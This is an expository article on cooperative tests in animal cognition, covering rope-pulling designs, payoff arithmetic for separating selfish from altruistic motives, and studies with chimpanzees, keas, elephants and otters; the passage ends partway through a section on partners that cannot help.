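# Cooperative Tests in Animal Cognition: Joint Rewards, Cooperation, Selfishness and Altruism

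## What is a cooperative test?

A cooperative test is an experiment in which two or more animals must act together to get a reward, usually food. This is normally a joint reward, meaning that the participants receive it only when their combined actions meet the test's condition. Researchers have run such tests since the 1930s, first on chimpanzees and later on monkeys, elephants, wolves, otters, parrots and rooks, among others. They want to know what an animal understands about its partner and why the two work together.

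The most common cooperative test today is the loose-string task. *Keas Perform Similarly to Chimpanzees and Elephants when Solving Collaborative Tasks* (Heaney, Gray and Taylor, 2017) describes a typical version with keas, large parrots from New Zealand. A wire partition ran down the middle of a wooden pen, so that two birds could see each other without interfering. A small wooden platform lay just out of reach, with a bottle top glued to each side as a food cup. A 45-centimetre rope ran through two loops at the platform's back corners, and its ends lay 30 centimetres apart, one for each bird. The experimenter removed two barriers to let both birds in at once.

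If one bird arrives first and pulls alone, the rope runs through the loops and the platform stays where it is. The partner's end slides out of reach, and neither bird eats. If both birds pull their ends together, the rope cannot run through the loops, so the platform slides in through a gap at the bottom of the pen and each bird feeds from its own cup. One pair of keas succeeded in 18 of their first 20 trials. The other pair needed three sessions to get from 15 out of 20 to a perfect score.

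Before the joint trials, Heaney and her colleagues taught each kea to bring in the platform alone by pulling both ends of the rope. For three of the four birds, the ends overlapped at first and then lay 1, 3 and finally 6 centimetres apart. The fourth, who had lost his upper beak, trained with the ends tied together. This stepwise training, which psychologists call shaping, took between 80 and 180 trials per bird. A kea in its first joint trial therefore already knew that the rope moved the food, but had not yet learned that it now needed a partner.

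### Crawford's heavy box

One of the first observations came from the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler, whose work on chimpanzees appeared in English in 1925. He hung food out of reach near a heavy cage. One chimpanzee shook the cage but could not move it. A second joined in, then a third, and together they rolled it under the food. One of them then climbed up and ate, while the other two got nothing. Hirata, Morimura and Fuwa (2010) retell the episode in *Intentional Communication and Comprehension of the Partner's Role in Experimental Cooperative Tasks*. They report that Köhler thought the three shared an aim and understood one another's intentions, but that he saw no trace of altruism.

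Meredith Crawford, at the Yerkes primate laboratory in the United States, turned this sort of episode into a repeatable experiment. In *The coöperative solving of problems by young chimpanzees*, Crawford (1937) placed food on a box outside the cage and attached two ropes to it. The box was too heavy for one young chimpanzee to pull in. His best-known pair, Bula and Bimba, learned to pull at the same time and could bring the box in with four or five short heaves.

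In the early trials the two chimpanzees failed to cooperate, so Crawford taught each of them to pull when it heard a spoken cue. He dropped the cue only once the habit was firm, and they kept pulling without it.

He then fed Bula until she no longer wanted the food on the box. Bimba, still hungry, poked her and pushed her hand towards the rope, and Bula pulled. Crawford filmed these sessions, and the primatologist Frans de Waal has for years shown the footage to audiences, who laugh because the scene looks so familiar. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Social Powers of Primates* describes one such lecture, where the footage showed the hungry animal tapping the other on the shoulder each time she tried to slip away.

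Bimba's prodding is good evidence that she had come to treat Bula as someone whose pulling mattered, but it isn't evidence of generosity, since she wanted the food herself. Bula's motive is less clear. She may have pulled to oblige a companion, out of trained habit, or to stop the prodding, and the film doesn't show which.

Crawford's later work also makes Bula and Bimba look less typical. He tested seven pairs of chimpanzees, and none cooperated spontaneously. They learned to cooperate only after long training, and they failed to transfer the skill to a slightly different problem, in which ropes hung from the ceiling. Animals that understood joint work in general should have found the second problem easy, so these chimpanzees had probably learned only a routine for one particular box.

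### Why the loose string replaced the heavy box

One weakness of the heavy-box test is that it doesn't penalize bad timing. An animal that pulls alone can try again because the ropes are still there. If two animals each pull a fifth of the time and ignore each other, they will pull together about a twenty-fifth of the time, or some seven seconds in every three minutes. If a few short joint pulls are enough, they will eventually eat, and the experimenter will record a success even though neither animal tried to cooperate. The primatologist Ronald Noë calls this "acting apart together".

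Animals do not always succeed in a cooperative test by chance. Satoshi Hirata and his colleagues in Japan covered a baited hole with netted stones weighing about 120 kilograms and released two young female chimpanzees, Tsubaki and Mizuki, into the enclosure. In the first session Tsubaki made 14 attempts and Mizuki 13, but their pulls coincided only three times. Twice they pulled in opposite directions, and the third time they stopped before the stones moved. Their attempts overlapped less often than random pulling would predict, and Hirata and colleagues suspected that each was avoiding the stones while the other was working there. The failure is hard to interpret because the test does not show whether the chimpanzees failed to realise they needed a partner or merely disliked working side by side.

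In the loose-string design, which Hirata introduced in 2003, a mistimed pull ends the trial. Hirata and Fuwa (2006) gave the first full account in English in *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) learn to act with other individuals*. They tested the same two chimpanzees with two styrene blocks, each carrying a piece of food, placed 70 centimetres outside the booth. A 160-centimetre pipe joined the blocks, so the two rope ends were further apart than a chimpanzee can stretch its arms. Only 10 centimetres of rope protruded into the booth on each side.

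Tsubaki and Mizuki had each practised alone with a single block and made no mistakes from the second session on. Together they failed all 30 trials, because each time one of them pulled one end and the rope came away. Hirata and Fuwa then made the task easier by leaving 130 centimetres of rope inside the booth at each end, so that an early pull no longer spoiled the trial. They shortened this length in stages over many sessions, and when it was back to 10 centimetres the pair succeeded in 92% of trials.

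Unlike the heavy box, this design made thoughtless pulling fail visibly, and experimenters could watch the animals improve. *Cooperating elephants mitigate competition until the stakes get too high* lists chimpanzees, bonobos, macaques, wolves, dogs, otters, ravens, rooks, keas and humans among the species that researchers have since tested with it. The design is also practical because the same rope and platform can be scaled to fit almost any animal that can pull.

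Success in a rope-pulling test does not prove that an animal understands its partner's role. Two animals released together often reach the rope and pull at the same time without taking each other into account. An animal may also learn to pull whenever it sees a partner and feels the rope go taut. Experimenters therefore add delay conditions, in which one animal arrives first and must wait, and recruitment tests, in which an animal can let a partner in.

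### Other devices

Researchers still use heavy loads to test cooperation. De Waal's group tested capuchin monkeys with a counterweighted tray that had two pull bars and a food cup in front of each monkey. Suchak (2013), in *Chimpanzees Cooperate in a Competitive World*, gave a group of eleven chimpanzees free access to a baited tray in their outdoor compound. One animal had to move a barrier while another pulled the tray in, and a harder version needed a third animal. *Ape duos and trios* points out that this kind of tray has an advantage over more elaborate machines, because the animals can see what their own pulling does and what the partner contributes.

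Handles and levers hide the link between the animals' actions and the food. In a series of studies from the 1990s, the French researcher Raphaël Chalmeau and his colleagues used a dispenser that dropped fruit into the enclosure only when two animals pulled its handles at the same time. Other teams had monkeys press paired levers. Capuchins did poorly on such machines and pressed as often without a partner as with one, which led some researchers to conclude that nonhuman primates were incapable of true cooperation. Yet capuchins did well when they could haul a tray towards themselves, and they pulled more when a partner was there. The difference was presumably due to the apparatus, so when a species is reported to have failed a cooperative test, the cause may be largely that the animals could not see how the machine worked.

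With rodents, experimenters often replace the handles with ports in the wall of a chamber. A sensor in each port detects the animal's nose, and food arrives if both animals poke within a short time of each other. For pigs, which like to root, the device can be a log that two pigs must lift with their snouts to uncover the food. A few tasks give each animal a different role. In one that Hattori and colleagues gave to capuchins in 2005, one monkey had to pull a tab before another could push a block somewhere else.

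### Cooperation, altruism and motive

Experiments on cooperation need to distinguish several things the word can mean. Some biologists define cooperation by its result. *Exploring the Cognitive Capacities of Japanese Macaques in a Cooperation Game*, for example, uses the word only for interactions that on average leave every participant better off. Suchak instead defines it by what the animals do: two or more individuals act together in a way that brings about, or could bring about, something they could not easily have got alone. She prefers this definition because lions and other social carnivores fail in most of their group hunts, and it would be odd to say that they cooperate only when they succeed. Suchak's broader definition is more useful here.

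Mutualism is cooperation from which every participant gains. For example, two neighbours might split the cost of a fence they both want. The standard loose-string trial, with food in both cups, is mutualistic when the animals succeed. Köhler's three chimpanzees cooperated in moving the cage, but two of them got no food, so the result was not mutualistic.

Altruism has two meanings, which are often confused. In the evolutionary sense, it is behaviour that lowers the actor's lifetime reproductive success and raises another's. A worker honeybee that feeds her mother's young instead of laying eggs is altruistic in this sense, whether or not she wishes anyone well. Biologists find such behaviour harder to explain than mutualism, because natural selection should eliminate traits that reduce an animal's number of offspring. The usual explanations are that the help goes to relatives, who carry many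 of the same genes, or that the recipient later returns it.

An altruistic motive is a wish for another's benefit for its own sake, whatever the effect on anyone's reproduction. Someone who finds a wallet and posts it back with no return address probably has one. A selfish motive is concern only for one's own reward, as when two strangers share a taxi just to halve the fare. *Touch-screen-guided task reveals a prosocial choice tendency by chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)* similarly treats altruism in terms of the actor's aim and egoism as the pursuit of one's own welfare.

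The taxi riders cooperate although neither cares about the other. Each pays half and gets home, so the arrangement is mutualistic. If one had proposed sharing because the other looked short of money, the ride and the savings would have been the same. An act can be mutualistic in its effect whatever its motive, and this is also true of the keas. A bird that cares only about its own cup has a reason to pull, and so does a bird that wants its partner fed, so we can't tell their motives from a video of them pulling the rope.

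Tsubaki or Mizuki sometimes got her own block within reach and let go of the rope before the other had finished. Hirata and colleagues never saw either chimpanzee keep hold until her partner had her food as well, and they concluded that each was pursuing her own goal through a shared action. This is only a hint about their motives, since a chimpanzee might let go without noticing that her partner still needed her. Tests that reward the partners differently deliberately separate their rewards in this way, but the results still need careful interpretation. *Task Design Influences Prosociality in Captive Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)* warns that an animal may benefit another to win a favour later or to avoid a fight.

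Social tolerance, finally, means being willing to let another individual stay close to one's food or eat from it, as when a person does not mind a friend taking chips from their plate. Tolerance can decide the outcome of a test, though it is different from both understanding and kindness. A low-ranking chimpanzee that expects a beating if it goes near the tray will stay away from the rope, even if it understands what the rope is for.

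### Four levels of cooperation, and the trouble with hunts

Cooperative acts also differ in how closely the participants fit their actions together. In 1989 the primatologists Christophe and Hedwige Boesch, who studied wild chimpanzees in the Taï forest of Ivory Coast, proposed four levels, which Suchak illustrates with a range of animals:

- **Similarity.** Individuals direct similar actions at the same goal without relating them to one another in time or space. Bees that swarm an intruder at the nest are an example.
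- **Synchrony.** They also match their timing. Thirty or more wrasse enter a damselfish's nest at about the same moment and overwhelm its defence.
- **Coordination.** They match both time and place. Lionesses fan out around large prey and time their attack.
- **Collaboration.** They take different, complementary roles. In the Taï forest some chimpanzees drive a colobus monkey in one direction, others block its escape routes or chase it, and another moves ahead to ambush it.

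On this scale, a loose-string trial requires coordination because both animals must do the same thing, pull on the same apparatus, at nearly the same time.

The levels describe behaviour, but the Boesches also used them to infer what the animals were thinking. They thought that collaboration required a hunter to consider the others' actions and perspectives, and that lions and wolves, which they believed rarely collaborated, might be unable to do this. Duguid and Melis (2020), in *How animals collaborate*, explain why many researchers resist this inference. Other biologists argue that complementary roles are quite common among hunting carnivores, and that simple rules plus some learning could produce them.

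In a 2011 computer simulation by Muro and colleagues, each wolf approached the prey to the nearest safe distance and then moved away from the other wolves to get a clear view. These two rules alone produced hunts that seemed to have chasers and ambushers, although no simulated wolf had any notion of a plan or of the other wolves' roles. The simulation does not show that real wolves are this simple, but it does show that a hunt can look like an ambush without being planned.

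The same doubt applies to chimpanzee hunts. A male who runs ahead of a fleeing monkey may be ambushing it to help the party, or he may just be going where he is most likely to catch it himself. The captor keeps the largest share of the meat and many of the others get some, so he would have reason to run ahead in either case. Field reports also differ between sites. Suchak notes that hunters seem to pursue prey individually at Gombe in Tanzania, match their movements at Ngogo in Uganda and divide roles at Taï, and that it is unclear whether the chimpanzees differ or the observers and their methods do.

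More observation alone would not settle this, because an observer cannot intervene. Nobody can hold one hunter back for thirty seconds to see whether the others wait, or rerun the chase with the meat going to a different animal. An experimenter with a rope and a platform can do the equivalent of both, but the setting is artificial, which may be a serious drawback. In *Engineering cooperation in chimpanzees* (2006), Melis, Hare and Tomasello pointed out that captive chimpanzees do worse in experiments than their behaviour in the wild would suggest. They suspected this was partly because earlier experimenters had paired animals without considering the relationship between them.

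## How is the reward arranged, and what can it reveal about motives?

An experimenter can decide in advance what each animal will get for every combination of actions. These payoffs limit what a test can reveal about motives. They are easiest to see if we treat the test as a game in the economists' sense, which is a list of what each player can do and what each then receives.

### The test as a two-player game

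Call the animals A and B, let each of them either pull or not pull, and count one piece of food as 1. In the standard loose-string task the payoffs look like this, with A's payoff first:

| | B pulls | B does not pull |
|---|---|---|
| **A pulls** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **A does not pull** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

A gets 1 if A and B both pull and 0 otherwise, so pulling never leaves A worse off.

Pulling a real rope takes effort. If the effort of one attempt cancels out the benefit of a tenth of a piece of food for A, pulling is worthwhile only when B joins in more than one time in ten. The game now has two stable outcomes, one in which both animals pull and one in which neither does, because in each case neither animal gains by changing its behaviour alone. A pair may therefore leave the food on the platform even though both animals want it and would get it if each expected the other to pull.

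In this game, an animal working alone earns nothing. If the experimenter adds a small, certain payoff for working alone, the game becomes a stag hunt, in which an animal that tries to cooperate gives up that payoff.

### Food rewards and reinforcement learning

The computer scientists Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo (2014), in *Definition and properties to assess multi-agent environments as social intelligence tests*, wanted a definition of social intelligence that would fit animals, people and machines. They note that experimenters motivate animals with food, and they call this "the same configuration" as reinforcement learning, in which a learner finds out by trial and error which actions bring rewards. They write that cooperative tests evaluate, among other things, an animal's readiness to deal with others and its selfishness or altruism.

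The idea of reward passed from animal psychology to computing. Barto (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning*, traces it to the psychologist Edward Thorndike, who stated the law of effect in 1911. Under this law, an animal becomes more likely to repeat a response in the same situation if satisfaction follows it, and less likely if discomfort follows. The word "reinforcement" entered the study of animal learning with the 1927 English translation of Ivan Pavlov's work on conditioned reflexes. Crawford published his heavy-box experiments ten years later.

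In 1948 the mathematician Alan Turing described a machine with a "pleasure-pain system" that would keep or cancel its tentative choices according to the stimulus that followed. Wesley Clark and Belmont Farley simulated this sort of learning on a digital computer in 1954. The ACM's announcement of its 2024 Turing Award credits Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton with developing the main ideas and mathematics of modern reinforcement learning in papers that began in the 1980s, and lists psychology and neuroscience among the inspirations. Crawford's test is about a decade older than the first proposal for a computer that learns from reward, and more than four decades older than the modern field.

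In reinforcement learning, a reward is usually a number. Barto describes it as coming from a critic who grades the result without needing to know the right action. A baited platform works similarly. It either brings food or doesn't, so a kea that pulls too early gets no hint of what it should have done instead. When a joint trial fails, neither bird gets food, and neither can tell from the empty cups which one was at fault.

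A programmer decides what a learning program maximises, so the reward is the program's goal by construction, whereas an experimenter controls only what food each animal receives, and its value depends on the animal. When Crawford fed Bula beforehand, the food on the box stayed the same, but she no longer wanted it. Likewise, a chimpanzee may not care about the fruit that lands in its partner's cup, and a test of altruism has to be designed to show whether it does.

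### When does the partner make a difference?

A joint reward is not enough to make a test social. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo imagine two agents in separate, identical mazes, each looking for its own way out. If an experimenter gave each agent the average of their two scores, their rewards would rise and fall together even though the agents never interacted. To exclude such cases, the researchers want a social test to have two properties, which they call reward dependency and action dependency.

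Reward dependency measures how much an agent's average reward changes with its partner. It is the difference between what the agent earns with one partner and with another, averaged over all pairs of possible partners. Suppose a kea always pulls on time and has three possible partners: one that also always pulls on time, one that does so half the time, and one that never pulls. The kea's average rewards with them are 1, 0.5 and 0. One way to score the difference between two rewards is to divide the gap by the sum. That gives 0.5/1.5, or a third, for the two better partners, and 1 for each comparison with the partner that never pulls. The average is about 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the kea's reward depends heavily on its partner.

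The two mazes would also show some reward dependency if the agents' rewards were averaged, because a quick partner raises the average. They lack action dependency, which measures how much an agent's behaviour changes with its partner, because each agent takes the same route whoever is in the other maze.

The loose-string task guarantees reward dependency for any animal that pulls, but action dependency varies with the animal. In their 30 failed trials, Tsubaki and Mizuki seem to have pulled much as they had when alone, so their actions hardly depended on each other, although their rewards did. An animal that pulls at once beside a prompt partner and waits for a late one has high action dependency, and the delay conditions described earlier test for this. Action dependency does not prove that an animal understands how the ropes work, because a low-ranking monkey that leaves the rope whenever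 a dominant one comes near also changes its behaviour with its partner.

Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo also propose a measure of "cooperative anticipation", meant to show how much two partners gain by coordinating their actions. They add what the two earn as a pair, subtract what each earns beside a partner that acts at random, and divide by four, which keeps the result between −1 and 1. In the pulling game, two animals that each pull half the time and ignore each other earn 0.25 apiece. Each also earns 0.25 beside a random partner that pulls half the time, so the pair scores 0, as it should when the animals are not coordinating.

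Two animals that always pull, whatever their partner does, earn 1 each as a pair and 0.5 each with the random partner. Their score is therefore (1 + 1 − 0.5 − 0.5)/4 = 0.25, although neither has anticipated anything. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo offer the measure only as a simplified approach, and in this game persistence raises the score as readily as foresight does.

### What a joint reward cannot separate

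Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo make agents cooperate by putting them into teams, which they define as sets of agents that receive exactly the same reward at every step. In *On the influence of intelligence in (social) intelligence testing environments* (Insa-Cabrera, Benacloch-Ayuso and Hernández-Orallo, 2012), simple programs moved around a small space and collected rewards from its cells. The setting was competitive when two programs in the same cell had to split what they found, and cooperative when all the programs put their rewards "in the same bag".

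A team reward takes more care to arrange with food, because two chimpanzees cannot both eat the same banana the way two programs can both receive the same number in full. The experimenter has to supply two bananas and keep each within reach of only one animal, which is why the loose-string task uses separate cups. If the food is in a single pile in the middle of the platform, the animals share an interest in pulling it in but compete for it once it arrives.

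Identical rewards make motives hard to see. Suppose that A values an outcome at its own reward plus *w* times its partner's reward. The number *w* is the weight that A gives to what its partner gets:

- If *w* is 0, A has a selfish motive and cares only about its own cup.
- If *w* is 0.5, a piece of food in the partner's cup is worth half a piece in A's own.
- If *w* is below 0, A is spiteful and would rather its partner went without.

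Under a joint reward, each animal receives 1 if the two act together and 0 if they don't. If *w* is the weight animal A gives to its partner's reward, A values acting together at 1 + *w*. That value is 1 for a selfish animal (*w* = 0), 1.5 for an altruistic animal with *w* = 0.5, and 0.5 for a mildly spiteful animal with *w* = −0.5, so all three pull. Only an animal with *w* below −1, which dislikes its partner's eating more than it enjoys its own food, would refuse. Successful cooperation therefore shows only that *w* is above −1, which nobody seriously doubted.

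When both rewards are always equal, A's own reward plus *w* times its partner's is its own reward multiplied by 1 + *w*. Caring about the partner therefore changes how much A values the reward, but not which action earns it. The remark that cooperative tests evaluate selfishness or altruism can hold only where the partners' rewards differ. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo measure social intelligence by the rewards that an agent earns, and they deliberately leave out traits such as generosity that need not raise the score.

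In principle, a joint reward could instead reveal *w* through effort. A selfish animal should give up once the effort outweighs a reward of 1, while an animal with *w* at 0.5 should continue until it outweighs 1.5. An experimenter could make the platform heavier and compare how hard an animal pulls when both cups are full with how hard it pulls for its own food alone. But the sight of a second full cup, or excitement at having company, might also make an animal pull harder, so the comparison would need controls for both.

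### Paying the partners differently

Changing the payoffs is simpler. Researchers write them as the actor's reward followed by the partner's, so 1/0 means one piece for the actor and none for the partner.

In a prosocial choice test, the actor chooses between 1/1 and 1/0. Its own meal is the same either way, so the options are worth 1 + *w* and 1 to it. An animal with *w* = 0.2 compares 1.2 with 1 and feeds its partner, while one with *w* = −0.2 compares 0.8 with 1 and does not. A purely selfish animal (*w* = 0) has no preference, so over many trials it should choose each option about half the time unless something else sways it. A steady preference for 1/1 therefore indicates that *w* is above 0. It doesn't show how large *w* is, because the actor gives up no food by feeding its partner, and an animal with *w* = 0.01 should choose the same way as one with *w* = 1.

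To measure the weight *w* that an animal gives its partner's reward, the experimenter has to make it give up something to help. If the actor must give up *c* pieces of food for its partner to receive *b* pieces, helping is worth *wb* − *c* to the actor, so it should help only if *w* is greater than *c*/*b*. When giving up one piece provides three, the threshold is a third. An animal with a *w* of 0.5 should therefore help, since 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, but it should keep its food if the partner would receive only one piece, since 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. The experimenter can narrow the range for *w* by varying these amounts. For example, an animal that gives up one piece to provide four, but not to provide two, has a *w* between a quarter and a half.

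The table shows how a spiteful, a selfish and an altruistic animal would value the options in each of the three designs. Each entry gives the value of the generous or cooperative option first, then that of the alternative.

| Design | *w* = −0.5 | *w* = 0 | *w* = 0.5 | Choosing the first option shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint reward: 1 each or nothing | 0.5 against 0 | 1 against 0 | 1.5 against 0 | *w* above −1 |
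| Prosocial choice: 1/1 or 1/0 | 0.5 against 1 | 1 against 1 | 1.5 against 1 | *w* above 0 |
| Costly gift: pay 1 to give 3, or keep it | −2.5 against 0 | −1 against 0 | 0.5 against 0 | *w* above 1/3 |

Experiments on rodents fall into much the same groups. *In search of prosociality in rodents*, a review, lists 16 cooperation tasks, 37 helping tasks and 27 sharing tasks. Most of the cooperation tasks reward both animals for a joint response. In the helping tasks, one animal can free another or spare it harm. The sharing tasks include the prosocial choice.

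Other payoffs set different limits on *w*, the weight an animal gives its partner's reward. In *Task Design Influences Prosociality in Captive Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)*, chimpanzees could pull a handle that delivered one piece of apple to themselves and three to a companion (1/3). Pulling is then worth 1 + 3*w*, so an animal with *w* at −0.5 would value it at −0.5 and not pull, although it would cooperate for 1/1. The chimpanzees pulled on every 1/3 trial. By this arithmetic, their *w* was above −1/3, a tighter limit than a joint reward can give.

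*Touch-screen-guided task reveals a prosocial choice tendency by chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)* combined several of these comparisons in tests of three mothers and their grown or nearly grown offspring. The actor could touch one of three shapes, which brought a cube of apple to both animals, to the actor alone or to the partner alone. These options are worth 1 + *w*, 1 and *w* respectively. Food for both is worth 1 more than food for the partner alone, whatever *w* is, so the choice between them tests whether an animal understands the shapes. In the final experiment, which offered two shapes at a time, all six chimpanzees passed this test, choosing food for both at least 96% of the time.

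Three of them, Ai, Ayumu and Chloe, also chose food for both over food for themselves alone, and food for themselves alone over food for the partner alone, in at least 93% of trials in each pairing. In the model, this puts their *w* between 0 and 1, meaning they cared about the partner's apple, but less than about their own. Pan, one of the mothers, chose food for both over food for herself alone in only 2% of trials, which puts her *w* below 0.

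The two daughters, Cleo and Pal, chose between apple for themselves and apple for their mother. Pal split her choices evenly, and Cleo fed her mother about two times in three. Taken literally, Cleo's *w* was above 1, which would mean that she valued her mother's food more than her own. The experimenters suggested instead that the daughters may have wanted to avoid trouble, because mother and daughter sat in the same booth, about 40 centimetres apart.

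### Other reasons for the same choices

The model assumes that an animal's choices depend only on the food that arrives in that trial, but Cleo's may have depended on what her mother would do next. Kopp, Kanngiesser and colleagues (2024), in *The proximate regulation of prosocial behaviour*, accept that helpful acts can have mixed motives, such as concern for the other, a wish for reward or the hope of a favour in return. Several of these motives would let a completely selfish animal pass a test meant to detect *w* above 0.

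The most obvious alternative explanation is that the animal expects the favor to be returned. Suppose it gives up one piece of food so that its partner gets three, and expects the partner to do the same for it half the time. It loses 1 piece and expects 1.5 back on average, so it gains by giving even if it puts no weight on its partner's reward (*w* = 0). An experimenter who ignored the expected return would conclude that *w* was above a third.

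Chimpanzees seem to respond to favours. *Apes reciprocate food positively and negatively* describes an experiment by Schmelz and colleagues in which one chimpanzee could either take a sure reward or let a second chimpanzee decide whether to feed only herself or both of them. The second was more likely to feed both if the first had appeared to take this risk, though the researchers had rigged the first chimpanzee's choice. The second chimpanzee's options were 1/0 and 1/1 either way, but her choice depended on what her partner seemed to have done. Her *w* was therefore not a fixed trait, and it may not have measured concern for the partner at all.

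The same problem affects tests that make the generous choice more demanding. In *Guinea baboons are strategic cooperators*, baboons that had been choosing to feed a partner then had to touch the generous symbol twice, one or three seconds apart, while the other symbol needed only one touch. A preliminary test had shown that they would avoid even the one-second delay if they could. All seven baboons that completed the experiment still chose the generous symbol much more often than they did with no partner present. They accepted a delay they would otherwise have avoided, but nobody can say how many pieces of food a three-second wait is worth, so the threshold *c*/*b* remains unknown. The researchers interpreted the behaviour as a way to keep cooperation going, which would mean that the baboons accepted the delay in return for later benefits.

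To rule out repayment as a motive, an experimenter can use partners who have never been able to give the animal anything. *With a Little Help from a Friend* describes an experiment by Felix Warneken and his colleagues in which chimpanzees at a Ugandan sanctuary helped people they barely knew and had never relied on for food or favours. This weakens the repayment explanation but doesn't rule it out, because chimpanzees used to humans bringing food might expect good things from any human.

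Pressure from a partner can produce the same behavior as generosity. If a companion's begging bothers a selfish animal more than losing a piece of food would, the animal will hand over the food to stop the begging. In several experiments, chimpanzees almost never helped unless the partner signaled its need, for example by reaching for an object. *Targeted helping and cooperation in zoo-living chimpanzees and bonobos* describes three possible explanations. The signals may be a form of harassment, they may make the partner's goal easier to understand, or they may merely draw attention to the apparatus. Only the second fits comfortably with an altruistic motive. Removing the signals cannot show which explanation is right, because all three predict less helping without them.

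Habit is hard to exclude because animals in these tests have usually had a lot of practice. A monkey that has earned food by pressing a lever a hundred times may press it again when the food goes to a neighbour. A liking for the sight of more food can also look like kindness. In the Texas experiment with the handles, chimpanzees that chose between 1/1 and 1/0 took the generous option 57% of the time. When the experimenters laid an extra piece of food beside the partner's empty bin, where it benefited neither animal, the figure fell to 50%. The same chimpanzees chose correctly 99% of the time when their own food was at stake, so they were paying attention. They had probably been slightly favouring the side with more food.

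Kopp and colleagues count an act as prosocial only if the animal intends the benefit, and they recommend controls such as running the test with and without a partner. A stricter control reverses the effect of the action. In *The nature of prosociality in chimpanzees*, Tennie, Jensen and Call (2016) let some chimpanzees release a box so that a partner could get food, while for others the same action kept food from the partner. If the chimpanzees cared whether the partner got food, out of kindness or spite, the two groups should have released the box at different rates, but they behaved alike.

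That result has two possible explanations, because an animal that cares but does not understand the box will also act the same in both groups. *Chimpanzee helping is real, not a byproduct* raised this objection, noting that nothing showed the chimpanzees in the blocking group knew what their action did. Jensen, Tennie and Call (2018), in their *Reply to 'Chimpanzee helping is real, not a byproduct'*, conceded that this might be true of their first experiment but not of their second. Because *w* can be estimated only for an animal that knows who gets what, a check like the one with the three shapes is worth the extra trials.

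### Motive and evolution

None of these designs measures altruism in the evolutionary sense. This is easy to confuse with an altruistic motive, partly because biologists use an inequality that looks almost the same. In 1964 William Hamilton argued that natural selection can favour a costly act if *r* times *b* is greater than *c*, where *r* is the genetic relatedness of the two animals, *b* is the number of offspring the recipient gains and *c* is the number the actor loses. Full siblings have an *r* of a half. If an animal has one fewer offspring because it helps its full sister have three more, *r* times *b* is 1.5, which is greater than 1, so a gene for helping in this way can spread. The condition can also be written as *r* greater than *c*/*b*, just as an actor in the costly-gift test should give if *w* is greater than *c*/*b*.

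But the letters stand for different things. In Hamilton's rule, costs and benefits are numbers of offspring, and *r* describes ancestry, which the animal need not know. In a food test, costs and benefits are pieces of fruit as the animal values them, and *w* describes what it wants. An insect can meet Hamilton's condition without wanting anything for its sister, and a chimpanzee can sincerely want a friend to eat without reducing its own reproduction, because the favour is too small to matter or because the friend returns it later.

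Kopp and colleagues avoid the word "altruism", partly because some biologists apply it to any help that involves a sacrifice, even if the recipient may return the help. Ai's choices in the touch-screen experiment are some evidence about what she wanted for her son, but almost none about evolutionary altruism, since a mother who feeds her own offspring may be helping her own reproduction, and the prize was only a one-centimetre cube of apple.

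## Do animals that succeed know that they need a partner?

Two animals may succeed together without either knowing that it needs the other. If they are released together, both may rush to the rope. An animal may also learn through rewarded practice to pull whenever it sees a partner or feels the rope go taut.

Company can also affect an animal without any practice. Animals often do more of a familiar action when they have company (social facilitation), and the sight of another animal handling an object draws attention to that object (stimulus enhancement). Either effect could make an animal pull more when a partner is at the rope. In an ordinary trial, this would look the same as understanding that it needs a partner.

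Duguid and Melis classify animal cooperation by what an animal understands about its partner's role. Cooperation is socially influenced when others affect what an animal does but the animal is unaware that its partner's actions affect its own success. It is actively coordinated when the animal knows something about what its partner contributes and acts on it, for example by waiting for the partner or fetching it. A passer-by who helps push a stalled car because other people are pushing is socially influenced, while a driver who finds the car too heavy and rings a neighbour's doorbell is actively coordinating. An animal that coordinates actively may know only that a partner has to be there, not what the partner has to do.

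Duguid and Melis add a category on either side of these two. In by-product cooperation, animals merely gain from acting near one another. For example, sailfish that attack the same shoal of sardines each find more injured fish to catch. At the other extreme, partners share a goal, know that they share it and feel committed to it, and they find evidence of this only in humans.

Experimenters distinguish social influence from active coordination by separately varying when the partner arrives, whether it can reach its rope, whether the tested animal can see it, and whether the partner is in the room.

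### Waiting for a late partner

In a delay condition, the first animal must leave the rope alone while food is in view. Joshua Plotnik and his colleagues gave elephants this test in 2011. They started with short delays and lengthened them, and the elephants learned to wait up to 45 seconds. While learning, the elephants made between 3 and 12 errors each, compared with 0 to 28 for chimpanzees in a similar test.

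Heaney and colleagues adapted the elephant procedure for four keas. The partner arrived a second or two late at first, then 5 seconds late, and the delay then increased in 5-second steps to 25 seconds. A kea moved up a step after three successes in a row and down a step after three failures in a row. One bird needed 45 trials and made 13 errors, while the others needed 108 to 124 trials and made 44 to 49 errors.

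The researchers then gave each bird 60 trials with delays of up to 65 seconds, in random order. The keas succeeded in 84% of all trials and in 83% of those with delays longer than any in training, so they hadn't just learned to wait 25 seconds. But a kea that follows the rule "pull when the other bird arrives" will also succeed after any delay, so the long waits are better evidence of patience than of understanding. The partner also often shook its door while trying to get in, which may have helped the waiting bird by distracting it from the rope.

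Rooks and grey parrots did badly. Amanda Seed and her colleagues reported in 2008 that none of their rooks waited for a partner. They then let six rooks choose between a platform that one bird could pull in and one that needed two birds and held twice as much food. Only two of the six seemed to learn to choose the solo platform when they were alone. In a 2011 study of three grey parrots, one bird waited for its partner but did not choose sensibly between a solo and a joint platform.

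Schmelz, Duguid and colleagues (2017), in *Cooperative problem solving in giant otters (Pteronura brasiliensis) and Asian small-clawed otters*, compared two family groups at Leipzig Zoo. Giant otters forage together in the wild and small-clawed otters mostly forage alone, so the researchers expected the giant otters to do better. Both groups often succeeded when the two rope ends came within reach at the same time. The researchers then lured the otters into another compartment and laid one rope end nearer the door, so the first otter back could reach it before another got to the far end. Success fell steeply in both species.

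When small-clawed otters succeeded, the second animal arrived on average 1.6 seconds after the first, compared with 1.8 seconds when they failed. Success may therefore have depended largely on whether the first otter happened to be slow to pull. With much more rope inside the enclosure, which gave the second otter more time, the success rate was between the earlier levels and did not differ reliably from either. When the rope was shortened again, the otters did no better than before.

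### When the partner is present but cannot help

An animal that waits for a partner may be responding only to the partner's arrival, not to whether the partner can help. To test this, Plotnik's team coiled the partner's end of the rope where the partner could not reach it, so the waiting elephant could not succeed even with a partner present. The elephants held back from pulling.

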